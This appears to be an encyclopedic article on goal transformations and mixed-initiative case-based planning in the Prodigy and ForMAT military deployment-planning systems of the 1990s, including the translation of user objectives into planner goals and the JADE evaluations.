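# Goal transformations in the Prodigy and ForMAT military planning systems of the 1990s

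## The planning initiative, the two programs and the air campaign

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that work out sequences of actions. A goal transformation replaces a planner's current goal, or set of goals, with a different one. Most planners keep the goal fixed and change only the plan. If half the aircraft for an airlift break down, such a program searches for another way to move the same four battalions by the same date, whereas a human staff might decide to move two battalions or accept a later date. Cox and Veloso (1998), in *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning*, built decisions like these into a planning program. They drew up a taxonomy of goal changes, implemented several and reported experimental results. "Continuous planning" in their title means planning in a world that keeps changing while the planner is still making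 and carrying out the plan.

Michael Cox and Manuela Veloso worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the home of a planner called Prodigy. In the mid-1990s, a US military research program funded a link between Prodigy and ForMAT, a tool military staff used to build deployment plans from old ones. The idea of transforming goals came out of this setting. Cox was still using it in 2017, when *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* (Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta) treated both forming a goal and changing one as transformations.

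### The planning initiative

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (known as DARPA for most of its history) and Rome Laboratory, an Air Force laboratory in upstate New York, sponsored the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative (ARPI). The contractor BBN ran the initiative's shared software, and BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) traces the program to a workshop in December 1989 and dates its start to January 1990. But the call for research proposals went out only in April 1990, and the participants held their kickoff meeting in February 1991, so much of the research began about a year after the official start.

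Universities did the basic research, industrial laboratories tried to combine the results, and a smaller group of contractors turned the most promising combinations into prototypes for military commands. The first prototype was DART, a tool for analyzing and revising transport plans. Its developers were installing it at the US Transportation Command in August 1990 when the buildup before the Gulf War began, and they spent the next months adapting it to that operation. According to BBN, one of its developers, DART cut routine plan analysis from three days to one. Transport remained the initiative's main subject for its first three or four years, until the fourth large demonstration addressed air campaign planning, a rather different military problem.

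In 1992 BBN and its partner ISX introduced the "technology integration experiment", in which several contractors would combine programs they had built separately and test the result against a baseline in what the organizers called a final exam. In one of the first six experiments, a General Electric program that reasoned from past cases chose military units to fill the roles in plans produced by SRI International's generative planner. A generative planner builds a plan from descriptions of actions, their preconditions and their effects. The later pairing of ForMAT with Prodigy similarly combined a program that used old cases with a generative planner.

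*Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution (JADE)* (Mulvehill, Hyde and Rager, 2001) describes that pairing as an integration experiment too, with PARKA, a University of Maryland knowledge base, as the third component. The experiment began under the initiative and continued under a successor DARPA program until 1999.

### How Prodigy plans

Prodigy works with states, operators and goals. A state lists the facts that hold at one moment. An operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is an objective in the planner's formal language, normally a condition that must hold in the final state. Prodigy searches for a sequence of operators that leads from a given initial state to the goal.

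In an invented example, a missile battery and a transport plane are both at a home base, and the goal is for the battery to be at a forward base. Three operators are available.

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load battery at X | Battery at X; plane at X | Battery aboard; battery no longer at X |
| Fly plane from X to Y | Plane at X | Plane at Y; plane no longer at X |
| Unload battery at X | Battery aboard; plane at X | Battery at X; battery no longer aboard |

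Prodigy compares the goal with the current state, finds the goal unmet, and looks for an operator whose effects include it. Planning researchers call this means-ends analysis. Here the only such operator is unloading the battery at the forward base. This requires the battery to be aboard the plane and the plane to be at the forward base. Neither is true yet, so both become subgoals. Loading the battery at the home base achieves the first, and its preconditions already hold. Flying from the home base to the forward base achieves the second, and its precondition also holds. The search has now worked backwards from the goal to the initial state and found three steps, but it has not settled their order.

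Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, explain how version 4.0 of the program does this. Prodigy keeps the steps it has found by working backwards in a "tail plan" and builds a strictly ordered "head plan" alongside it. On each cycle it either adds a step to the tail plan to achieve an unmet condition, or moves a step whose preconditions all hold to the end of the head plan and updates the state as though the action had taken place. In the example, loading and flying are both possible at the start. If Prodigy applies the flight first, the plane leaves without the battery, and the program must either backtrack or bring the plane home. If it applies loading first, it can then apply the flight and the unloading, which achieves the goal and ends the search.

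Even this small problem involves several choices. *JADE*, a 1999 paper by Mulvehill and Caroli, lists them: which goal to work on, which operator to use for it, which objects to plug into the operator, and whether to apply a step now or keep looking for subgoals. The reasons behind such choices make up the plan rationale, the record of which goal each step serves and which alternatives the planner passed over. Prodigy/Analogy, a version of the program, stores that rationale with each finished plan and reuses it on new problems.

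Changing the goal is not one of the choices in Prodigy's planning cycle. Without the plane, these operators yield no plan, and nothing in the cycle would lead Prodigy to try for a nearer base or a smaller force. According to Veloso and colleagues, planning research traditionally assumed that only the planner's actions change the world, that the planner has all the relevant facts, and that a goal is either satisfied or not. Prodigy's design is reasonable under those assumptions, but military planning violates all of them. Preparing a large operation can take hours or days, and during that time the staff may well learn of changes that affect the plan.

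### ForMAT and the deployment file

ForMAT, the Force Management and Analysis Tool, began at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, as an aid for gathering knowledge from military planners. BBN later took over its development. ForMAT was intended for staff at the large regional commands, such as Pacific Command in Hawaii, who decide which units go to a crisis and in what order.

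The planners produce a file called the Time Phased Force Deployment Data (TPFDD). It lists which combat and support forces move, from where to where, when, and by what transport. Entries in an early draft may be generic ("fighter aircraft"), and planners replace them with real units as the plan develops. They also have to check that the military can supply the force and that the available transport can carry it.

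A TPFDD consists of many short records, one for each unit or item to be moved. Maybury (1995), in *Distributed, Collaborative, Knowledge Based Air Campaign Planning*, reprints a record for an Army Patriot missile battery. The record has codes for the battery's origin, port of departure and destination, a priority number, and fields for the amount of cargo. The battery embarks on day 10, counted from the start of the deployment, and arrives between day 11 and day 15. By Maybury's figures, a small plan can contain 10,000 distinct force requirements and a large one 200,000.

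The Patriot record does not include the reason for sending the battery. The mission is in a separate document, the operation plan, which may be stored for years before it is needed in a crisis. Mulvehill and Caroli considered it a weakness that the existing files had no explicit link to the course of action the forces were meant to support. This is a particular obstacle for a planner like Prodigy, which starts from a goal and cannot use a list of units until they are connected to a goal.

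ForMAT's basic item was the force module, a reusable group of combat and support units inside a deployment plan, often with the supplies to sustain them for at least 30 days. Users could label each module with attributes such as its function, service and mission, and search a library of old plans by those labels. If a search for Air Force military police found too little, ForMAT could move up a hierarchy of terms and search for all Air Force security units. This is the retrieval half of case-based planning, which means making a plan by finding a similar past plan and adapting it.

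In 1995 the library held 322 cases from 17 TPFDDs. By 1999 Mulvehill and Caroli reported 431 force modules from 33 TPFDDs, with 17,169 records. That is about 520 records per plan, a small fraction of the number Maybury gives for even a small plan. For security reasons, the data came from unclassified exercises and hypothetical cases. The library was therefore big enough to show that the method worked, but it was not a fair sample of the plans a command would have on file.

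### Objectives in an air campaign

The staff who plan an air campaign start with what the campaign is supposed to achieve. In the 1990s the Air Force was adopting a method called strategies-to-tasks, in which planners break each objective down into more specific ones until they reach something that aircraft can do. *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems*, by Valente, Blythe and colleagues, reproduces an example with six levels.

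| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| National goal | Maintain survival |
| National security objective | Deter or defeat aggression |
| National military objective | Deter or defeat large-scale regional military aggression |
| Campaign objective | Attain air superiority |
| Operational objective | Suppress the enemy's ability to launch air sorties |
| Operational task | Destroy key hardened support facilities at airbases |

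For Prodigy's purposes, every row is an objective, meaning a phrase that a human planner wrote in ordinary language, even though the top row is labeled "goal". Only the last row has forces assigned to it, which are squadrons of F-15E aircraft with laser-guided bombs and their supporting planes.

Different people are responsible for different levels. In *Multi-Perspective Models of the Air Campaign Planning Process*, Kingston and Lydiard (1996) of the University of Edinburgh mapped the process from interviews with serving and former Air Force planners. In their account, the commander in chief of a theater receives political direction and gives guidance to the commander of a joint task force. That commander passes it to the officer in charge of the air component, whose staff write the air campaign plan. Their models accordingly list theater objectives, air objectives and air tasks separately,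 and group them by the part of the enemy's society or forces they concern, such as key production, national infrastructure or fielded forces.

In the models, an air campaign plan covers about six months. The daily air tasking order covers 24 hours but takes 36 hours to produce, so the staff have to start each order without knowing how the missions flown before it takes effect will turn out.

This version of the Edinburgh document needs some care because it includes objections from Checkmate, the Pentagon group of expert air planners that had supplied much of the material. The reviewers called one section "completely wrong". They saw the central task of planning as turning the theater commander's intent into a strategy, with objectives as a tool for making that strategy executable. They also objected to the statement that planners negotiate with a commander whose objectives seem unreasonable,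 and described the process as "more of a feedback loop". The general order of levels agrees with the strategies-to-tasks example and a similar diagram in Maybury, and is safe to rely on, but how objectives are revised in practice is much less certain.

People wrote the upper levels of the air campaign plan themselves, typing them into the Air Campaign Planning Tool, a program that ISX developed with Checkmate's planners. The tool stored each objective as an unrestricted line of text, so a program could display a line like "Gain air superiority in the western region" but do little else with it. Valente, Swartout and Gil, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), worked out a more structured form in discussions with Checkmate, for use in the initiative's fourth demonstration. They describe it in *A representation and library for objectives in air campaign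 plans* (1996).

The grammar was based on the sentences planners already wrote, which were very regular. Nearly all consisted of a verb followed by the things it applied to, sometimes with a restriction on time, area or resources, and fewer than thirty verbs covered them all. The grammar let an editor offer valid ways to complete a sentence while leaving planners free to write whatever they liked. It also changed what some of them wrote. When the experts had to spell out the structure, they concluded that "Conduct operations", until then a common objective, was meaningless, since everything in an air campaign is conducting operations.

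INSPECT, a program from the same institute, uses the grammar to check an air campaign plan after people have written it. It looks for objectives with no parent or no children in the hierarchy, contradictory time restrictions, and parent objectives that are narrower than one of their children. It also looks for gaps, such as a plan with no objective for protecting friendly forces, and makes a rough check of resources, flagging any objective that requires a type of mission that none of the available aircraft can adequately fly. INSPECT lists each problem with its level of seriousness, an explanation and possible fixes.

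Valente, Gil and Swartout (1996), in *INSPECT*, wrote that in their experience air campaign plans always contained errors or inconsistencies. According to the later account, the program had found unintentional mistakes in every plan their experts produced. These are the developers' own reports, but they fit the description of large plans that many people keep changing. The resource check is the closest to goal transformation because it identifies an objective that lacks the resources it needs. The user then decided whether to find more aircraft, accept the risk or rewrite the objective.

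### Two separate strands

ForMAT and Prodigy/Analogy planned force deployment. Their joint system, called MI-CBP and later part of JADE, helped a user choose and adapt groups of units to send to a crisis. The air-campaign examples come from Cox and Veloso's 1998 work, in which Prodigy changes its goals when resources in the world change. The two projects are easy to confuse because they share a planner and two authors, and because both military problems were of interest to the initiative.

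There is no evidence that ForMAT and the goal-changing planner ever ran together as one air-campaign system. Mulvehill and colleagues describe JADE as a tool for force deployment, and the goals that reach Prodigy through it concern which forces to send. Maybury treats ForMAT and the Air Campaign Planning Tool as separate programs for different jobs. The contents list of the initiative's collected papers (AAAI, 1996) likewise shows separate chapters on Prodigy's stored rationale, on building and revising force deployment plans, and on evaluating air campaign plans.

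Two cases come close to being exceptions. At a military demonstration in 1994, a collaborative planning tool called TARGET sent requests for forces to ForMAT, which answered with a ranked list of force modules. Maybury's sample request is for Air Force mission aircraft for Korea, but ForMAT treated aircraft as units to be found and sent, and did not choose what they should attack. SRI International's *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* reports the second case, an experiment that joined the Air Campaign Planning Tool to a generative planner, but the planner was SRI's own SOCAP.

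Evidence from one strand therefore does not apply to the other. JADE's ability to produce a preliminary TPFDD in under an hour is not evidence that changing goals improves a plan. Nor can a successful test of goal changes in a simulated air campaign establish how a deployment planner using ForMAT would respond to them.

### The main papers, 1994 to 2007

- **1994:** Veloso's book *Planning and Learning by Analogical Reasoning* sets out the method behind Prodigy/Analogy.
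- **1995:** Alice Mulvehill publishes on ForMAT, and Maybury surveys it alongside the air-campaign tools.
- **1996:** The initiative's collected papers appear, with the chapters on Prodigy and on force deployment.
- **1997:** Veloso (1997), in *Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning*, written with Mulvehill and Cox, presents MI-CBP.
- **1997:** Cox and Veloso (1997), in *Supporting Combined Human and Machine Planning*, describe an interface for planning by analogy.
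- **October 1997:** Cox and Veloso (1997), in *Controlling for Unexpected Goals when Planning in a Mixed-Initiative Setting*, take up the goals that human users give a planner.
- **1998:** Veloso, Pollack and Cox publish on monitoring the world during planning, and Cox and Veloso on goal transformations.
- **1999:** Mulvehill and Caroli describe JADE.
- **2001:** Mulvehill, Hyde and Rager deliver the final report on JADE.
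- **2007:** Cox and Chen Zhang publish *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, on GTrans, an interface in which the user changes the goals directly and Prodigy does the planning.

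## Turning a human planner's objectives into goals Prodigy can pursue

A staff officer who wants a missile battery overseas is likely to write "send the battery", but a goal in Prodigy must be a condition on the final state, such as "the battery is at the forward base". Researchers who set problems for their own planner routinely write goals in this form, but military staff using ForMAT had no reason to.

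Cox and Veloso discussed this mismatch at a Portuguese artificial intelligence conference in Coimbra in October 1997. They were studying mixed-initiative planning, in which a human and a program both propose and change parts of the plan. They had found that traditional planners have more difficulty as the human gets more latitude, and they described three sorts of "unexpected goals" that users may enter. Users name actions as well as states, state goals at different levels of abstraction, and list top-level goals together with subgoals. Their paper on the interface attributes part of the difficulty to differences in how people and machines plan. People often start with a plan they remember and adapt it. Since an old plan contains purposes, steps and named units, someone who works this way could easily enter a mixture of them.

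Cox and Veloso report that Prodigy met all three challenges when they joined it to ForMAT. The small airlift problem, with some invented additions, shows why each challenge causes trouble and how a planner like Prodigy can deal with it. The fixes follow from how Prodigy searches, but the software linking it to ForMAT may have implemented them differently.

### Actions where Prodigy expects states

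A planner's goal is what Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues call a partial world state, meaning that it includes only the facts that matter. For example, the goal "the plane is at the forward base" doesn't specify where everything else is or how the plane got there.

Suppose a user enters the action "fly the plane to the forward base" as a goal. No operator lists an action among its effects, so Prodigy's search fails before adding any steps, even though Prodigy has an operator for that action.

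Military guidance is usually written this way. The air campaign objectives that the ISI researchers studied were nearly all verb phrases, and deployment tasks are similar. Mulvehill and colleagues show how a parser in JADE, the later system, turned the guidance for a disaster relief mission into a list of tasks, including search and rescue, humanitarian assistance and security for US forces. Each task had Honduras filled in as the place and another field still blank. All of these are activities, and humanitarian assistance has no obvious final state, since relief workers can carry it on for months. The nearest condition a deployment planner can achieve is having suitable relief units in Honduras.

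One repair replaces the action with its main effect:

1. Match the user's verb to an operator, here the flying operator.
2. Fill in the operator's variables from the rest of the phrase, so that the aircraft is the plane and the destination is the forward base.
3. Pick the effect for which people normally perform the action. For a flight, that is the arrival of the plane.
4. Give Prodigy that effect as its goal and let it plan as usual.

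The third step requires information that is not in the operator, because an operator lists its effects without ranking them. Cox and Veloso cite work by Fink and Yang on "primary effects", the effects that a planner may choose an operator to achieve. Someone has to mark these in advance, or a program has to select them automatically.

The repair assumes that the user wants the usual result of the action and doesn't mind how it is achieved. The first assumption fails for an evacuation. If the user enters "fly the civilians out of the capital", the main effect of the flight is still an arrival somewhere, but the user cares about the departure. A planner whose goal is "the civilians are at the coastal airport" would reject a good plan that took them to an island instead.

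Sometimes the user wants the action itself. A patrol flight along a border, for example, begins and ends at the same base. If the patrol is translated into a goal for the aircraft's final position, that goal already holds, and Prodigy returns an empty plan. The error is subtler when the user writes "fly the battery to the forward base" because the roads are unsafe. If the translated goal is only that the battery be at the forward base, and Prodigy also has an operator for road transport, it may send the battery by truck, which satisfies the goal but is unacceptable to the user.

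A domain author can ensure that the plan includes the action by adding an artificial effect to the operator. Flying the plane to the forward base would then also make true the fact "the plane has flown to the forward base", which no later action removes. If that fact is the goal, Prodigy has to include a flight. This also works for the patrol if the flying operator records the route. But Prodigy must then use the user's method even when the user mentioned flying out of habit and would have welcomed a cheaper alternative.

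Taking every action literally would also defeat much of the purpose of an automated planner, which can find the steps itself when a user states only what should be true at the end. Tran makes a similar point in *Goals vs. Actions as User-Facing Representations for Robot Programming* about tools for novice robot programmers, who find it cumbersome to specify a detailed sequence of steps. A translator therefore has to work out whether a verb names a required action or just describes a result, and the verb alone is often not enough to tell.

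### Goals that are too general or too specific

Early drafts of a TPFDD contain generic entries because the user may know what kind of unit is needed without having chosen a specific one. Prodigy's operators, however, act on particular objects. The initial state can record that battery A is at the home base, but it has no location for "a missile battery" in general. If Prodigy receives the goal "missile battery at the forward base", with a type name where it expects an object, it cannot identify a unit to load onto the plane.

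To repair the goal, the translator finds the term in the planner's hierarchy of types and replaces it with a variable restricted to that type. The goal becomes "some missile battery is at the forward base", and Prodigy can try each battery in turn until one gives a workable plan. Suppose there are three batteries, and the plane starts at the home base.

| Battery | Present location | Steps needed to have it at the forward base |
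|---|---|---|
| A | Home base | Three: load, fly, unload |
| B | Coastal base | Four: fly to the coastal base, load, fly to the forward base, unload |
| C | Forward base | None |

Battery C already satisfies the goal, so Prodigy returns an empty plan. This would be useless to a user who wanted another battery at the forward base. The translation dropped the word "send", which implied that something should move. If the translator limits the choice to batteries that are not yet there, A becomes the easiest choice and Prodigy produces the familiar three-step plan.

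Even then, choosing A assumes that the batteries differ only in ways recorded in the planner's data. The user might prefer B because its crew has just trained with the host country's forces, or might have left the entry generic so that another headquarters could choose. In the second case, the program has done more than the user requested. It has also made the plan more fragile, because if A later becomes unavailable, a planner that kept only "battery A at the forward base" has no record that B would have been acceptable.

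The number of choices also grows quickly. If a plan needs four battalions and ten are available, there are 210 possible groups of four. A planner that fills four slots one after another has 5,040 possible assignments (10 × 9 × 8 × 7), many of which differ only in which battalion fills which slot. The translator can make an abstract goal acceptable to Prodigy, but choosing units well still requires a preference from the user or a past plan.

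Users can also be too specific. A planner who copies an entry from an old deployment may type "battery A" when any battery would do. Prodigy accepts this goal because it names a real object, but if A is under repair, the search fails even though B is available. The solution is to replace the named battery with its type and let Prodigy choose one. This is riskier than filling in a blank because it overrides something the user wrote. For example, a host government might have agreed to receive only battery A.

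The relation in a goal can be vague too. "The forward base is protected" could mean that a missile battery is there, that fighters are patrolling above it, or both. Prodigy needs an operator or rule that makes "protected" true before it can work on the goal, and whoever writes that rule decides what protection means. If the rule includes only missile batteries, the planner will never propose fighters, and the user may not realize that the rule has narrowed the objective. Cox and Veloso later distinguished changes to the relation (generalization and specialization) from changes to the things it relates (abstraction and concretion).

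### Goals listed with their own subgoals

A user might reasonably enter "load the battery" and "send the battery to the forward base" on separate lines. Replacing each action with its main effect gives Prodigy two goals, "the battery is aboard the plane" and "the battery is at the forward base". Each goal makes sense on its own, but no sequence of loading, flying and unloading can satisfy both at once, because loading removes the battery from the base and unloading removes it from the plane.

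The problem comes from treating every line as a condition on the final state, when the user meant the first line as a stage on the way to the second. A translator can discover this by working backwards from "the battery is at the forward base", as Prodigy does anyway. The unloading operator achieves that condition and requires the battery to be aboard, which matches the user's other entry. The translator can then remove "the battery is aboard" from the final conditions and require only that it be true at some point in the plan. In this case the change loses nothing, since Prodigy would have generated the subgoal by itself.

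An achievable list of goals can also lead to a wasteful plan. Suppose that securing an airfield requires a missile battery and any one police unit to be present. A battery is already there, and two police units, P1 and P2, are available at home. The user enters "secure the airfield" and "send a police unit to the airfield", and the translator turns the second entry into "P1 is at the airfield". If Prodigy works on that goal first, sending P1 also meets the police requirement for securing the airfield. But if Prodigy starts with securing the airfield, it may choose P2. It then has to send P1 as well to meet the other goal, so the plan uses two police units when one would have been enough.

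Both plans achieve every goal on the list, so a test for correctness won't distinguish them. In 1993 Perez and Veloso had already described interactions between goals that affect a plan's quality but that a planner cannot infer directly from its operators' preconditions and effects. They proposed acquiring extra control knowledge to guide the planner's choices during search. In the airfield example, a rule could make Prodigy work on the police unit first, or use P1 wherever the securing operator needs police. The user's subgoal would then guide the choice of unit for the larger goal, and the plan would not need a second delivery.

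This repair assumes that the police unit is there to secure the airfield. The user may instead have wanted one unit for the airfield and another for a nearby supply depot, but not mentioned the depot because the second unit's purpose seemed obvious. Merging the two entries would then leave the depot unguarded. The more a separate requirement resembles a subgoal, the more likely the planner is to mistake it for one.

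An explicit link from the user removes much of the guesswork. Mulvehill and colleagues describe how a JADE user can connect force modules as parents and children, and they give an example with four modules under a parent for evacuating noncombatants. These links connect groups of forces, not goals, but a program can use them to recognize that the smaller groups serve a common purpose. The links don't show whether one child could also do the work of another.

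*A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003) later addressed a related problem. A plan sketch is a user's outline of how to reach a high-level objective. Earlier work required each sketch to have at least one legal completion according to the planner's knowledge, while this framework deals with sketches that have none. The two lines about loading and sending the battery would fail the earlier requirement if they were read as final conditions. A program that only reports "no valid completion" would be correct, but would give the user little help in correcting the list.

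### How translation changes the goal

Let *S(g)* be the set of final states that satisfy goal *g*. Comparing this set before and after translation shows exactly how the goal changed. Suppose there are three missile batteries, A, B and C, and *g* is "some missile battery is at the forward base". Then *S(g)* contains every state in which at least one of them is there. If the translator binds the goal to battery A, the new set contains only the states in which A is there, so a state with only B at the base no longer satisfies the goal. Replacing "battery A" with "some battery" expands the set again.

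Before the change, Prodigy can reach no state in *S(g)* for the impossible pair of loading goals. Moving "the battery is aboard" out of the final conditions leaves a goal that a three-step plan can achieve. The aircraft, batteries and bases start in the same places, so the different outcome comes entirely from the new goal.

An action needs a slightly different comparison because it restricts the plan and not just the final state. The main effect of a flight to the forward base is that the plane is there. A round trip includes this flight but does not end with the plane at the base. If the plane starts at the base, the empty plan leaves it there without any flight. Replacing the action with its main effect therefore rejects some plans that satisfy the user's words and accepts others that do not.

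Prodigy plans for the formal goal it receives, whatever the user intended, so a different formal goal can produce a different plan or none at all. A successful translation can fairly be called interpretation, with the user's real goal staying the same throughout. If any battery would do and the user is happy with A, for example, the program has found an acceptable way to carry out the original intention.

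Translation can involve the same operations as the resource-driven goal changes that Cox and Veloso studied in 1998, such as replacing a type with a narrower one, but for a different reason. A planner that loses half its aircraft and plans to move only two battalions deliberately reduces the user's goal. A translator that picks battery C and returns an empty plan also gives the user less than requested, but no shortage forced the change, and the user may not know that the goal is different.

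## Adapting a past plan in ForMAT, with the human accepting suggestions

ForMAT's users copied force modules from old plans. These modules still contained the old mission's places, dates and assumptions, and ForMAT did not yet suggest how to revise them. Prodigy could help with this once it could receive the new mission's goals in a usable form.

MI-CBP, short for "mixed-initiative case-based planning", was the system that connected the two. ForMAT and Prodigy/Analogy remained separate programs and exchanged messages in real time, so suggestions could arrive while the user was still building the plan. The procedure has six steps:

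1. The user enters the mission's objectives in ForMAT and links them.
2. ForMAT sends them to Prodigy/Analogy as goals.
3. Prodigy/Analogy looks through its stored plans for one with similar goals.
4. It replays the stored rationale of that plan on the new problem, which shows what still applies and what doesn't.
5. It sends suggestions back to ForMAT, such as a past plan to start from or a change to the one the user has copied.
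6. The user takes up a suggestion by copying or editing force modules, or carries on without it.

The fourth step makes this more than a search engine for old plans, and it depends on having stored the right information.

### Replaying the reasons behind a plan

Prodigy/Analogy reuses an old solution by going back through the decisions that produced it, a method called derivational analogy. Some other case-based programs edit the old solution itself until it fits. Veloso and Carbonell (1993), in *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY*, automated the whole cycle of acquiring, storing and using cases, so that the planner could build and draw on its own.

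According to CogSci Summaries, a site with readers' notes on research papers, Prodigy/Analogy stored a justification at each choice point. The justification could be a programmed rule, a learned rule, a past case, or guidance from the user. During replay, the planner can check whether the reason for each old decision still holds. If so, it repeats the decision without searching through the alternatives. It can skip decisions that served goals not in the new problem. Where the old case provides no usable decision, it goes back to ordinary search.

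In the invented airlift example, suppose an old plan sent a missile battery and a police unit to the forward base in the same plane, but the new mission needs only the police unit.

| Step in the old plan | Recorded purpose | In the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Load battery at home base | To have the battery aboard for unloading | Drop |
| Load police at home base | To have the police aboard for unloading | Keep |
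| Fly to forward base | To have the plane where both units must unload | Keep, for the police only |
| Unload battery | To achieve the goal "battery at the forward base" | Drop |
| Unload police | To achieve the goal "police at the forward base" | Keep |

This is easy to work out by hand for five steps, but deployment files are much longer. A planner who removes a missile battery from a real TPFDD also has to find the mechanics, ammunition and fuel trucks that were going only because of the battery. Any trucks that also serve other units should stay. With a record of what each item is for, a program can trace everything that depended on the abandoned objective and keep whatever still has another purpose.

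The same record helps when one force replaces another. If the new plan protects the base with fighters instead of a missile battery, the steps for loading and unloading the battery are no longer needed, because fighters fly there themselves. But the fighters need a ground crew, which the old plan didn't have to deliver. Replay can identify the steps to remove, but ordinary search has to add the steps that deliver the crew.

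The rejected alternatives in the rationale are useful for a similar reason. Suppose the old plan used a plane because a bridge on the road to the base could not support the missile launchers. A police unit in light vehicles could cross it. Unless the record includes the reason for rejecting the road, the program will repeat the flight instead of reconsidering the cheaper option.

The underlying planner is complete, so it will eventually find a plan if its operators allow one. A badly chosen case may therefore waste time, but it won't make the problem unsolvable. An unrecorded purpose is a greater risk. If the old battery was also there to reassure the host government, but the recorded objectives included only air defense, the program will recommend dropping the battery as soon as the air threat disappears.

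Prodigy could store all this about its own plans because it made the decisions itself. ForMAT's library held plans that people had built, and the files left out their reasons. Veloso, Mulvehill and Cox wrote in 1997 that their main technical approach to this problem was to have the user specify and link objectives, from which the system would capture the rationale. This takes the user some extra work, but far less than explaining every choice. It also produces a less detailed record than Prodigy's own.

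### A hurricane relief plan for Honduras

Mulvehill and colleagues illustrate the exchange between user and planner with the relief operation in Honduras after Hurricane Mitch struck in 1998. Their screenshots come from JADE, the successor to MI-CBP, and may not all come from one session, but they cover each stage of the work.

The guidance directs US Southern Command to provide disaster relief, and JADE's parser turns this guidance into the list of tasks for Honduras. A program called the Front End collects the mission's goals from ForMAT and passes them to Prodigy, along with facts about the situation.

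The main screen lists force modules retrieved from earlier plans, each with a number, apparently a similarity score, that falls from 5 at the top to 3 at the bottom. Few of the modules sound related to hurricane relief. They include a Marine expeditionary force with an aircraft carrier group, a brigade task force from an infantry division, and the top module of a plan to evacuate noncombatants from Sri Lanka. The list also includes the Army's 45th Support Group, from an older plan labeled BEL97.

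A separate window displays suggestions under four headings: new, accepted, rejected and ignored. Six new suggestions are visible. One is to change the ports of arrival and destinations to places "in or near HONDURAS". Each of the other five is to copy, create or modify a force module for a particular goal: temporary bridges, a bypass, sending troops, humanitarian assistance or disaster relief. To act on a suggestion, the user drags it onto a folder.

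Another screen shows the 45th Support Group as a module in the new plan, MITCH, with Honduras as its destination country. Someone evidently copied it from the old plan and changed the geography. JADE automatically reminds the user about geographical changes whenever a module enters a plan, because they are easy to forget. If the user saves the finished TPFDD to the library, it becomes a case for later missions.

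The forces can change in two ways. The user can replace one module with another, perhaps choosing the support group over the Marine force for the same relief goal. JADE can also suggest a preferred force and, if the user accepts, search the retrieved modules for it. In both cases the user makes the final choice from options the program has narrowed.

None of the visible suggestions replaces an objective. The five about force modules concern the forces needed to meet the goal, which they leave unchanged. The one about geography replaces the old plan's destination with Honduras to fit the goal set by the new mission's guidance. That goal, "the support group is in Honduras", differs from BEL97's, but nobody was still pursuing the BEL97 goal, so this was not a goal transformation. A goal transformation would have needed a change during the new mission, such as settling for a ferry instead of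 temporary bridges because no bridging unit was available.

The support group module also shows how coarse the links between forces and objectives were. It has 19 records, including a heavy engineer battalion, a helicopter company, trucks, an air ambulance unit, a surgical detachment and a laundry service. Two of the goals shown on the screen, constructing a bypass and disaster relief, are linked only to the module as a whole. If local crews opened the road before the Americans arrived, the engineers might well become unnecessary while the surgeons were still needed. A planner could tell from the links that the module had lost one of its two goals, but not which of the 19 records to remove. Prodigy's record of its own five-step airlift is more informative. To get the same detail in ForMAT, someone would have to link individual units to goals or split the module into smaller ones.

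### Three difficulties with the interface

Cox and Veloso hoped that people and programs together would make better plans than either could alone. In their 1997 paper on the interface to Prodigy/Analogy, they sort the difficulties they met into three groups, which concern differing planning styles, the display of the plan, and the human users.

The difference in style becomes a problem when the user and Prodigy work on the same plan. The user may edit whatever looks wrong, in any order, while Prodigy ties each decision to a goal. If the user deletes the police unit from a copied plan, Prodigy has to determine which of its decisions that edit reverses, and whether the user objects to that unit or no longer wants any police. Cox and Veloso considered planning by analogy a suitable framework for joining the two styles because it already combined old cases with generative search.

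They thought the display had to show the user the planning process as well as the plan, and found this complex to do. On the Honduras screen, for example, a user can see that the Sri Lanka evacuation plan scored 4, but can't tell from the number whether the match came from the type of transport, the need for medical units or something less relevant. The user also can't tell what would have to change. Without seeing the reasons, the user must either trust the suggestion or redo the comparison by hand.

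Veloso and the other designers of MI-CBP believed that users relied strongly on past experience. Later trials of JADE complicate this view, since Mulvehill and colleagues report that many users were puzzled about how to reuse previous plans and force modules. The two observations can both be true. An officer who remembers last year's evacuation knows why it included a hospital ship and what went wrong with it, but in a stranger's force module finds only a list of units, some labels and perhaps a goal. Stored rationale is meant to supply the missing knowledge, but it can do so only if someone enters it and the interface displays it.

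### From demonstrations to military exercises

The evidence for MI-CBP itself comes from a demonstration in which Veloso and the other designers applied it to force deployment. They concluded that its suggestions made human planners more efficient, but their summary of the work gives no figure for this, and neither of the later JADE reports cites a controlled comparison, such as one between planners who used ForMAT with and without Prodigy. The demonstration established that the two programs could work together on a military problem, but not that the suggestions led to faster or better plans.

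Mulvehill and Caroli wrote in 1999 that preparing a TPFDD took "days or weeks" and that JADE would reduce this to about an hour. The final report of 2001 also says an hour, but for a preliminary plan. Its appendix on Pacific Command refers to an "80% deployment solution", which leaves the rest to the staff. The report doesn't give timings for individual planners, describe the plans they built in that time or measure how much correction those plans needed.

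An hour is still plausible for a first draft. If a library already contains a suitable module with dozens or hundreds of records, dragging it onto a map is much quicker than entering those records again. But this saving comes mostly from ForMAT's library and the map interface, so we couldn't tell how much Prodigy contributed even if the one-hour figure is accurate. Finishing a draft that quickly would also depend heavily on having a similar plan on file.

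The most formal test was the Joint Expeditionary Force Experiment of 2000 (JEFX 2000), where JADE supported crisis planning in an exercise scenario. JADE's developers attended the three preparatory rounds before the main experiment, installed the software, trained the military operator and added some of the features the operator requested. They also prepared a library of force modules for the scenario.

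The evaluation team found that JADE met the required standard on six capabilities:

- searching old plans rapidly for usable force modules;
- producing TPFDDs with an explicit hierarchy;
- building a plan by dragging modules on a map, with suggestions;
- linking force modules to the objectives in the commander's guidance;
- planning and revising a deployment from that guidance, a force list or other information about the situation;
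- producing a TPFDD in fairly fine detail, given enough past plans and an experienced planner.

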